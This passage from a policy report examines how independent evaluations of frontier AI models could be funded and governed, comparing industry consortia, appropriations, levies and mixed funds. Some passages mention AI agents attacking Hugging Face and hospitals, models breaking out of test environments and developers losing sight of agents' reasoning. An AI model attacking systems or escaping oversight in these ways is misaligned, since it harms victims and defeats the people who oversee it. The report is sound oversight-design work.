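The second evaluator can test released models without warning, through an ordinary customer account. These tests would also help show whether the developer gave the first evaluator the same version it sells to the public. They wouldn't work for a model still inside the company, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

Official approval isn't enough to keep evaluators honest. Gujarat's auditors needed certificates from the state, which could withdraw them for false reporting, but they still misreported when the plants they audited hired them. American proposals to license AI evaluators could run into the same problem if developers still choose and pay the evaluators.

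The fall in pollution is even less likely to carry over to AI developers than the fall in false reports. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study, so the plants had good reason to fear an accurate audit. A voluntary consortium gives a developer much less reason to fear a bad evaluation.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, has taken money from vehicle makers for more than 45 years to study the harm air pollution does. A 1977 law required the makers to test the health effects of their emissions. They had poor relations with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, and each side produced research to defend its own position. Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, said in his talk *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*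 that the head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives decided to find a better way. They launched HEI together in 1980.

The EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on who sits on HEI's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. One chooses studies through open competition, and the other reviews the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plan, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. HEI publishes all results, whether or not they suit the sponsors, with a commentary from the reviewers. It takes no policy positions, because readers might then see its later findings as support for those positions.

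HEI has produced nearly 400 studies, reanalyses and literature reviews. The EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis of two major studies of air pollution, one of them Harvard's Six Cities study, and HEI gave its team access to all the data. Opponents in a regulatory fight seldom agree on who should check the evidence, so their shared request is a good sign that both sides trusted HEI. But Greenbaum was describing his own organisation, and he doesn't discuss cases where sponsors tried to interfere.

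The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, along with the EPA. The board's chair is a former head of the US nuclear regulator, and most of the other directors are current or retired academics. None appears to work for a vehicle maker or the EPA, though one chairs the board of a motorists' club.

The institute's funding has become less balanced. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to that programme, the EPA's share of the programme's funding fell from 45% to 30%. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for energy research, up from $2.4 million, so it still supplied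 more than half of the institute's total revenue of $13.3 million. The institute spent more than it received in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

An AI consortium could copy HEI's committees fairly easily, but its evaluators would have to judge individual sponsors and work faster. HEI mostly studies pollution that many companies produce together, so its findings rarely single out one sponsor. An AI evaluator has to report when a particular company's model is dangerous, perhaps weeks before the company planned to sell it. HEI also works slowly. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a review from the institute's early years, found that only four of its 49 research projects were complete. A developer might replace a model before a committee working at that pace had approved a study of it.

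### How AI evaluators get their money

Most independent AI evaluators are non-profits, according to CNBC. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the attack on Hugging Face. That removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still used OpenAI's computing credits and needed OpenAI's permission to see the records. Donors can influence an evaluator too, and some may own shares in AI companies.

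Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Outside investment can help an evaluator refuse a demanding customer for a while, but investors eventually expect sales.

Since September 2026, developers have also promised to host embedded assessors, who work inside the company instead of testing a finished model from outside. Anthropic justified paying Faculty directly by saying the work was important and urgent. Faculty's parent, Accenture, may want other business from a developer, so the evaluation fee may be only part of the financial relationship. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to use their own money to try parts of the arrangement.

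OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

Anthropic has promised its assessors employee-like access, but has acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Embedded evaluators would see far more than outsiders do, but working closely with a client can make it harder to judge the client impartially. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research to this effect, although they found that incentives can still change what auditors report.

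### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers and the company disagree about why they were fired.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

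Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any. The researchers wrote in a public letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that OpenAI's remaining staff would now think they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside groups.

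OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. OpenAI published no details, saying it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

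*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that. The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right.

A shared budget should allow for either possibility. If the researchers are right, a developer can weaken an evaluation by removing the staff who help with it, even if the evaluator accepts no money. If OpenAI is right, a developer needs a way to act on a real breach of confidence without appearing to punish people for helping an evaluator.

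The consortium's access agreement could list what a developer's staff may share and name the people who deal with the evaluator. If the developer dismissed one of them during an evaluation or within a year of it, an independent reviewer would examine the evidence in confidence and publish a short conclusion. The developer would also have to appoint a replacement within a few days so the evaluation could continue.

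### Choosing and paying the evaluator

A consortium should hire an administrator to run its evaluations and have this person, or a small committee without ties to the members, choose the evaluators. The administrator could keep a list of qualified organisations for each kind of test and draw from it at random. A developer might reasonably object if an evaluator also worked for a rival, but the administrator should decide whether the objection is valid, so that a developer can't reject every evaluator except the one it wants.

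The fee has to cover the real cost of the work, and the consortium should set it before the draw. A flat fee gives the evaluator a reason to do as little as possible, so the contract should specify the tasks and the number of attempts at each. If the evaluator finds something alarming and needs another month, the administrator should be able to pay for it from a separate allowance without asking the developer.

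Rotating evaluators is probably a weaker protection than it seems. Gujarat's rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. American legislators considered compulsory rotation for company auditors in 2002, with support from three former heads of the SEC, but didn't adopt it. Each new team also needs time to learn how a developer's internal systems work. A consortium that assigns evaluators at random has less need for rotation. If it wants a limit anyway, it could change the lead evaluator every three years and have the old and new teams overlap for one model.

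### The right to publish

The evaluator should have a contractual right to publish its findings without the developer's approval. The developer needs time beforehand to check the report for trade secrets and dangerous details, such as instructions for an attack that still works. Thirty days would usually be enough. During that time, the developer could ask the evaluator to remove specific passages but not to change its conclusions, and the administrator would settle any disagreement. The evaluator should mark each removal in the published report and explain the reason for it.

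A developer might also prevent publication by cancelling an evaluation that is going badly. The consortium can discourage this by announcing each evaluation when it starts or, if that would reveal a secret model, soon after the model's release. Readers could then see, for example, that an evaluator had started 12 evaluations but published only ten reports.

The evaluator also needs a faster way to raise urgent concerns. If it finds that an unreleased model can break out of its test environment, a report 30 days later may be too late. The contract should let it immediately tell the developer's board, the consortium's administrator and any public authority with the power to act.

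### A board that members don't control

A consortium that hires evaluators should have a majority of directors from outside its member companies, although a board made up of members' employees, like the Frontier Model Forum's, can suit a body that writes technical briefs.

A bare majority of outside directors may not be enough. On a board of seven with one director from each of the three members, the members need to persuade only one of the four outsiders to win a vote. On a board of nine, they need two of the six. Decisions about who evaluates a model, what the evaluator publishes and whether to end its contract should go to a committee made up only of outsiders.

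Who appoints the outside directors and who can remove them also matters. At HEI, the industry needs the EPA's agreement on the board, so it can't fill the seats with sympathetic people. A consortium without a public partner could let universities, insurers and large customers nominate some of the directors. Outside directors should serve fixed terms of perhaps four years, and members should be able to remove them only for serious misconduct. The terms should end in different years so that members can't replace all the outside directors after one unwelcome report.

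Members could still approve the total budget by the double majority suggested earlier, because they provide the money. But they could then punish an evaluator by cutting the whole evaluation budget the following year. The three-year payment commitments would make such a cut slower and easier to notice.

### Shares, future jobs and published accounts

An evaluator's staff may have a larger personal stake in a developer than their employer does. Suppose a staff member earns $400,000 a year and still has $2 million of shares from an earlier job at Anthropic. A bad report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost that person $100,000, while a bad report on a rival's model could raise the price. Outside directors and staff who evaluate members' models should therefore own no shares in any member. Anyone who can't sell yet should disclose the holding and not work on any developer's models until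 they have sold. If a developer is publicly listed, staff could also trade on results before publication.

Future jobs are harder to deal with, because the developers pay well and employ many of the people who understand these models. A long ban on joining them would drive good evaluators away. The consortium could instead require evaluators to take a paid six-month break before joining a developer whose model they recently tested. If four of the 40 evaluation staff left for such jobs each year, the breaks would cost about $800,000 a year, less than 3% of the $30 million evaluation budget. Evaluators who receive a job offer from a member should also have to report it immediately and stop work on that member's model until they turn the offer down.

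The consortium should publish yearly accounts that list each member's cash and in-kind payments and each evaluator's fees. Evaluators should disclose what share of their total income comes from AI developers, including what a parent company earns from consulting for them. An evaluator that gets 5% of its revenue from a developer can afford to lose the contract much more easily than one that gets 60%.

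### Whether outsiders know enough

The people who understand a frontier model best usually work for its developer. A board of outsiders might choose the wrong tests or miss the importance of a result, and an evaluator without full access might reach a confident conclusion from incomplete evidence. These concerns are reasonable, given how small METR's team was when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Kevin Werbach, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the network of evaluators is "not robust enough right now".

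But members can contribute their knowledge without controlling the evaluation. At HEI, sponsors help set priorities, but scientists choose the studies. Developers' engineers could similarly suggest tests, explain how a model works and point out errors in a draft. The evaluator could publish their comments alongside its answers so readers can judge any disagreement.

Much of the gap in access is the developers' own choice. A company that refuses to show evaluators its training records can't fairly complain that the evaluators haven't seen them. The consortium should agree on a minimum level of access with all its members in advance, and each report should state what the evaluator asked for and didn't get.

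Lack of experience takes longer to fix. Evaluators learn by working with unreleased models, which few people outside the developers can do at present. Hiring developers' former employees helps, as long as they follow the rules on shares. In the meantime, it is sensible to have a few directors from the member firms on the board, who can warn the outsiders about a technically foolish plan but can't impose their own.

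### Antitrust limits

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers four main antitrust risks when AI developers cooperate on safety in the United States. Each could arise in a shared safety budget:

- **Restricting output.** Members agree to delay every model that fails a shared test.
- **Fixing prices.** Members agree to add the same surcharge to their products to cover their dues.
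- **Dividing the market.** One member agrees to stay out of medical products if another stays out of cybersecurity.
- **Sharing sensitive information.** Members learn one another's costs, customers or release dates.

Delaying unsafe models is the hardest case, because it may be what a safety consortium wants. It is less risky to publish the test results and let each developer decide separately whether to release its model, but this is a weaker safeguard, since a developer may worry that a rival will release first. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action may deter useful cooperation, and that the US government should offer clearer guidance and legal protection. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. That same year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their joint general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had been in place since 2000.

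An independent administrator can prevent much of the harmful exchange of information. If B learns from a testing calendar that evaluators have booked three weeks in March for A's new model, it can guess A's release date and bring its own forward. The administrator can keep the calendar private and tell members only that 12 models are due for testing that year.

Using an administrator doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If the administrator passed one member's release plans to another, or members agreed on prices over lunch after a board meeting, a court could still treat them as conspiring. A lawyer should approve each meeting's agenda and attend the meeting, and staff who set prices or plan products should stay out of the consortium's work.

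An administrator independent of the members also helps with complaints from firms outside the group. A small developer that fails an evaluation can more easily claim unfair treatment if its three largest competitors chose the test and judged the result. The consortium should apply the same published criteria to members and outsiders, and let any firm appeal to reviewers who work for none of its competitors.

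## Choose between consortium money and public money

Governments already pay for some of the testing a consortium would do, and no developer can punish a public evaluator by withholding dues. Before setting a budget, members should find out what testing governments fund now and how dependable that funding is.

### What public testing bodies have to spend

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release. It puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. That month the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. The Treasury's announcement doesn't specify the period the money covers. Added to its usual funding,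 the new money would give the institute £186 million if spent in one year, or £106 million a year if spread evenly over three.

The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which it lists separately from the £66 million. It values the computing at more than £1.5 billion, but that figure covers the whole national programme, not just the institute's share.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department and has had far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in fiscal 2024. A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to grant the money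 in a separate act.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The office is part of the European Commission, so its spending is hard to separate from the Commission's. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside organisations to help it evaluate models.

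Legal power didn't guarantee the AI Office enough money. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says the office needed such tests before its enforcement powers took effect but lacked the capacity to produce them. The charity has reason to stress this gap because it raises money for such work, but it also funded the tests.

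| Body or fund | Latest comparable figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | The institute's funding, without its access to public supercomputers |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | Money that Congress set aside for its predecessor |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million, offered in 2025 | Contracts with outside evaluators, without the office's own staff |
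| Frontier Model Forum | $3 million in fiscal 2025 | Operating revenue, without the time of members' staff |
| AI Safety Fund | $12 million since 2023 | Grants and running costs, including philanthropists' money |

The UK institute receives about 30 times as much a year as the developers' consortium, and nearly twice the hypothetical budget of $50 million. CAISI's figure is from fiscal 2024 and may be well below its current spending. Even so, 李 reports that some people planning the developers' standards authority want it to supplement CAISI's tests, though they haven't decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

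Governments can free-ride on one another just as firms do. When the UK institute finds a flaw in an American model, people everywhere benefit, but only British taxpayers pay for the test. A government may therefore spend less on testing than the world needs, even if it spends as much as its own citizens need.

### Developers' money in public projects

Some developers already pay into government-run funds. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute leads, gives grants for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The institute reports that the total later reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

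OpenAI's share is $7.5 million, two and a half times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025. The whole project is worth about $36 million, three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, philanthropists, and bodies from Canada and Australia as backers. Amazon's contribution includes free cloud credits, so part of the total may not be cash.

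According to The Alignment Project, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The total is roughly all the money the backers had announced, so a second round needs new funding.

The developers don't choose the grantees. Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project* reports that the UK institute oversees the selection, a philanthropic organisation administers the grants, and OpenAI has said its money won't influence which projects win. This separates the developers from grant decisions better than the AI Safety Fund has since their own consortium took over its management.

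When the UK government launched the project, it named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who was also on OpenAI's board, as an expert adviser. OpenAI hadn't yet contributed money, and there is no sign that he favoured the company. But a fund that accepts money from a developer should bar that developer's directors from advising on applications, however good their judgement is.

The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced in October 2026, will depend much more on developers' contributions. The government is giving £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the total at "up to £300mn", but the lab can't use model credits to pay biologists.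 If OpenAI earns a 70% margin on credits, supplying £100 million of them would cost it about £30 million.

The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee that includes people from industry. It will start by working on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Funder influence matters less for that work than for evaluating a donor's model. The lab could still come to rely on two companies' products, because scientists who use free credits to build their methods around those products may find it expensive to switch. If the lab later studies whether OpenAI's models help people make biological weapons, it should pay for that study from the public £100 million.

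### What changes when a legislature pays

Public bodies are usually funded by appropriations, money that a legislature grants for a set period. Taxpayers can't opt out as consortium members can, and an appropriation doesn't shrink when one developer has a bad year. But legislators can change it at each renewal, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI.

They can also be late. The American fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate's draft of the act that funds CAISI's parent department is dated 12 November. When Congress misses the start of the year, it usually extends last year's funding temporarily, and agencies generally can't start new programmes with that money. In 2025 it failed to agree even on an extension, and much of the government closed for 43 days. Agencies continue some urgent work during a shutdown, but a testing centre can't count on its work qualifying.

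The same draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), shows how closely legislators can control spending. It gives one trade agency $590 million and limits its official entertaining to $294,300. It also gives the agency an extra year to spend $102 million of the total and lets it keep $12 million in fees. The agency needs permission for both because unspent money normally expires and American law normally sends fees to the Treasury. These rules make it hard for a public body to build up a surplus, or to save for a year with four incidents unless the legislature creates a fund for that purpose.

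Public bodies have to answer to auditors and elected committees, which a private consortium can avoid if its founding agreement lets it. Public bodies are at a disadvantage on pay. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, half of what the hypothetical budget allows for an evaluator. The UK institute has nevertheless recruited more than 100 technical staff, including former leaders of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some good people will accept less money for an interesting public job, though that may not be true in every specialism or remain true as developers' salaries rise.

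A consortium can't compel developers the way a government can. A developer that refuses a consortium access can at worst lose its membership, while one that defies the EU's AI Office risks a very large fine. But governments don't always have this power over AI developers. The UK institute tests unreleased models because their developers agree. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October not to release systems they can't control. The government was still considering which legal duties to add.

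CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, which in May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI's evaluations aren't independent of industry, partly because it describes itself as industry's main contact in government. Her argument is strongest on access, because a developer can't cut CAISI's budget after a harsh report but could stop giving it early access to models. A public evaluator without legal powers therefore depends on developers for access, as METR does, even if its income is secure.

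Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and funding from both governments and philanthropists. Mixed funding would make each institute less dependent on any one funder. But the institutes would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models unless a law gave them access. A dozen small institutes might also struggle to protect a model's weights.

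Political support can change a lot within a year. In mid-2026 Founders Pledge warned that backing for the UK institute had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. It was paying for polling and press work to defend the institute. A few months later the Chancellor announced the extra £120 million. The warning may have been too gloomy, or the campaign and the year's security incidents may have changed ministers' minds.

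Industry can also influence public funding. techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, says in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more funding for the institute. It may value the institute's work, but firms also have an interest in letting taxpayers pay for testing. In the United States, 李 reports, a draft order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia objected publicly.

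### Public money that misses its purpose

The US Nuclear Waste Fund shows the risk of setting a levy's rate before its budget. Under a 1982 law, nuclear operators paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour they generated, and the federal government was supposed to start taking away their used fuel by 1998. The fee brought in about $750 million a year. The government spent billions studying a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, abandoned it around 2010, and has never opened a permanent storage site for the fuel.

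Operators kept paying until 2014, after a federal court ruled that the government couldn't justify the fee without a plan for the waste. The fund still holds more than $40 billion. Legislators had a reason to leave the money alone, because the fund's income counted towards reducing the federal deficit, while spending any of it required an appropriation that competed with other programmes. Taxpayers have also paid operators more than $10 billion, from a different account, in damages for the government's broken promise.

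A private consortium couldn't have kept collecting for so long, because its members would have left. The fund would also have stayed smaller if the fee had been based on a yearly budget for the work. An AI levy could also build up unspent money if a legislature fixed it as a percentage of revenue, the developers grew quickly, and the testing body needed permission each year to spend it.

American states, by contrast, spent their tobacco money freely, but mostly on things other than tobacco control. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep making yearly payments for as long as people buy cigarettes. The states had sued over the cost of treating smokers, and the agreement didn't require them to spend the money on prevention. GAO found that between 2000 and 2005 they put about 30% into health care, 23% into covering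 budget shortfalls and less than 4% into tobacco control. Some states sold their future payments to investors, so they can't easily redirect that money to prevention now.

Health care was a reasonable use of the money, given what the lawsuits were about. But the money did little to prevent smoking, because nothing in law prevented legislators who faced a deficit from using it. If a government settles a case against an AI developer after a serious incident, the settlement should specify how the money will be used.

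Public funding can also vary sharply from year to year. Congress gave the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new computer systems in federal agencies, $25 million a year from 2019 to 2021 and an extra $1 billion in 2021. In 2024 it took back $100 million. The fund got $5 million in 2026, and both chambers' proposals for 2027 would give it the same, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). A testing body funded this way couldn't hire sensibly. If it recruited 100 evaluators in a good year, it might have to dismiss most of them three years later, and they would probably go to work for the developers they had been testing.

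Fines are no steadier. The US Crime Victims Fund depends on fines from federal cases, and Congress decides each year how much of it to release. Senators propose to make $1.95 billion available for 2027, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses concern about whether the fund can keep supporting victims. The statement directs the Justice Department to keep reminding prosecutors that penalties can go into the fund. Such reminders could encourage prosecutors to seek penalties to raise money, an incentive FINRA tries to avoid by leaving fines out of its operating budget.

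The closest comparison to an AI incident exchange is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns American states, cities and schools about cyberattacks. A non-profit runs it, and for years federal money let thousands of local governments take part for free. In 2025 the federal cybersecurity agency cut that money in the spring and ended its funding agreement in September, and the centre began charging for membership.

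The centre survived because a separate organisation ran it and could charge fees. But fees are hardest on small towns with few security staff, and attackers may reach other governments through those towns. An AI exchange that started with public money and later charged for access would lose small developers first, because fees would be hardest on them too.

### Levies that make the industry pay

A government can also make developers pay for their own supervision, as EU law does with very large online platforms. The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the bill mainly by number of users, a form of budget-first apportionment. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit for the previous year, so loss-makers pay nothing.

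That cap would leave a levy on AI developers badly underfunded. Suppose member A makes a profit of $6 billion, B makes $9 billion, and C makes a loss. They would owe at most $3 million, $4.5 million and nothing, which together would cover 15% of the $50 million budget, however dangerous their models were. A cap of 0.06% of revenue, as suggested earlier for a consortium, would allow up to $60 million from the same firms.

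Meta and TikTok challenged the EU fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set their payments for 2023. The court found that the Commission should have first adopted its method of counting users in a general rule, rather than setting it out in the decisions addressed to each company. It kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this. The ruling did not affect the principle that platforms can be made to pay, but it shows why a legislature should settle the contribution base before any company is charged.

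American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, about what it would cost to test one model under the hypothetical budget. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. Under a useful condition set by Congress, the FDA can collect the fees only if its ordinary appropriation stays above a minimum that rises with inflation.

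The condition discourages legislators from replacing public money with fees. Suppose an AI testing body gets $50 million from taxpayers and $30 million from a levy, and the levy stops if the public part falls below $50 million. If the legislature cut its part to $40 million, the body would lose the levy too and have only $40 million left. Most legislators would probably decide against halving the body's budget to save $10 million. If they made the cut anyway, the body would lose $40 million, rather than the $10 million it would have lost without the condition.

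The evidence on whether the fees made drugs less safe is mixed. In return for the fees, companies got deadlines for the FDA's decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA staff disputed some of their data. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster approval under the fee system saved at least 140,000 years of patients' lives, and that unsafe drugs took away at most about 56,000.

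The second study doesn't transfer well to AI, because patients may die waiting for a drug, while a few weeks' delay to a new model seldom leads to a death. The deadlines are more relevant, because developers who pay a levy would certainly ask for some. A testing body could accept a deadline for starting an evaluation, since meeting it depends mostly on the body's own efficiency, but refuse a deadline for finishing one. The FDA also negotiates its fee programme with the industry every five years before Congress renews it, so the companies that pay can regularly bargain over how the agency works.

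The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board avoids some of that bargaining. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies provide most of its money through a compulsory fee proportional to their market value, and brokers pay a smaller share. The SEC approves the budget each year. Fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so the board gains nothing by imposing them.

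This arrangement would suit a body that checks AI evaluators. Developers would fund the body, but it would inspect the evaluators, so a developer couldn't soften a verdict on its own model by putting financial pressure on the inspectors. Secure income didn't protect the board from politicians, though. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, and the proposal failed only in the Senate.

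### Four sources compared

In the table, a mixed arrangement means a public body runs a fund that developers and philanthropists add to, as with the Alignment Project.

| | Consortium | Appropriation | Levy | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Whatever members agree to pay | Depends on competing political priorities | Can cover the full cost if the budget comes first | Larger than either source alone, but credits can exaggerate the total |
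| Stability | Weak unless contracts bind members for years | Can change every year | Good once the law is in force | Each round may need new pledges |
| Speed | Months to set up, days to spend | Slow to start and sometimes late | Slowest, since it needs a law and may face a court case | Fast if the public body already exists |
| Access to models | By contract with members | Voluntary unless a law compels it | The same law can compel it | By agreement with the donors |
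| Independence from developers | Weak without outside control | Strong on money, weaker on access | Strong unless payers negotiate the terms | Depends on who chooses the work |
| Independence from politicians | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Coverage of non-members | Only if they agree | Possible | Every firm above a legal threshold | Possible |
| Surplus | Credits against dues | Expires or goes to other uses | Lowers next year's fee, or piles up if the rate is fixed | Follows the grant agreement |

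The entries describe typical cases, and how a body is designed can matter more than where its money comes from. A consortium with outside directors and three-year commitments may be more independent and stable than a public body that relies on goodwill for access and a yearly vote for money.

### Which work suits which source

Consortium money is best for work that depends on speed and frankness between rivals. An engineer who has just found a jailbreak that works on everyone's models needs to tell four competitors the same afternoon. The employer's lawyers will agree more readily if the message doesn't go to an agency that could fine the company. The information exchange costs $2 million in the hypothetical budget, so even a weak consortium can afford it. Consortium money also suits an on-call team for containing incidents, since members can give the team access in advance and it can respond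 without waiting for a minister.

The case for public money is stronger for investigating serious incidents. When agents break into a hospital or another company, the victims haven't chosen to join a consortium, and they need findings from someone the developer doesn't pay. The UK's 2026 Budget included £40 million (about $54 million) for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That is more than five times the $10 million the hypothetical budget sets aside for a year's incidents, though the British money may cover several years. The unit will have trouble investigating a company in California without an agreement between the British and US governments.

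A levy is the best way to fund testing of models before release. The cost is predictable, every developer of a powerful model should pay, and the law that imposes the charge can also require access to the models. In the hypothetical budget, staff and computing for evaluation cost $25 million. Suppose a fourth developer, D, has revenue of $25 billion and refuses to join a consortium with A, B and C, whose combined revenue is $100 billion. Under a levy proportional to revenue, D would pay $5 million and the other three $20 million. Without a levy, the consortium would have to test D's models at its own expense or leave them untested. A government can charge D for selling in the country even if D is based abroad.

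Mixed funding suits research grants and new test suites. Neither requires anyone to compel access, a pause of a few months does little harm, and a public body can choose the projects while developers contribute computing. Governments that want firms to add money should match the firms' payments, because a lump sum may replace what the firms would have given.

A levy of this kind is unlikely to be ready soon, and models need testing in the meantime. A consortium with an independent administrator is a reasonable way to pay for evaluation until a public body can take over. The founding agreement should reduce members' dues by the cost of any task that moves to a levy or an appropriation. Otherwise members will pay for that task twice and look for a way to leave.

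Members should also plan to take evaluation back if a legislature stops funding the testing body that took it over. The consortium would need the right to use that body's test suites, a current list of qualified evaluators and a formula for billing members at short notice. Keeping these ready would cost far less than rebuilding them while new models were waiting for release.
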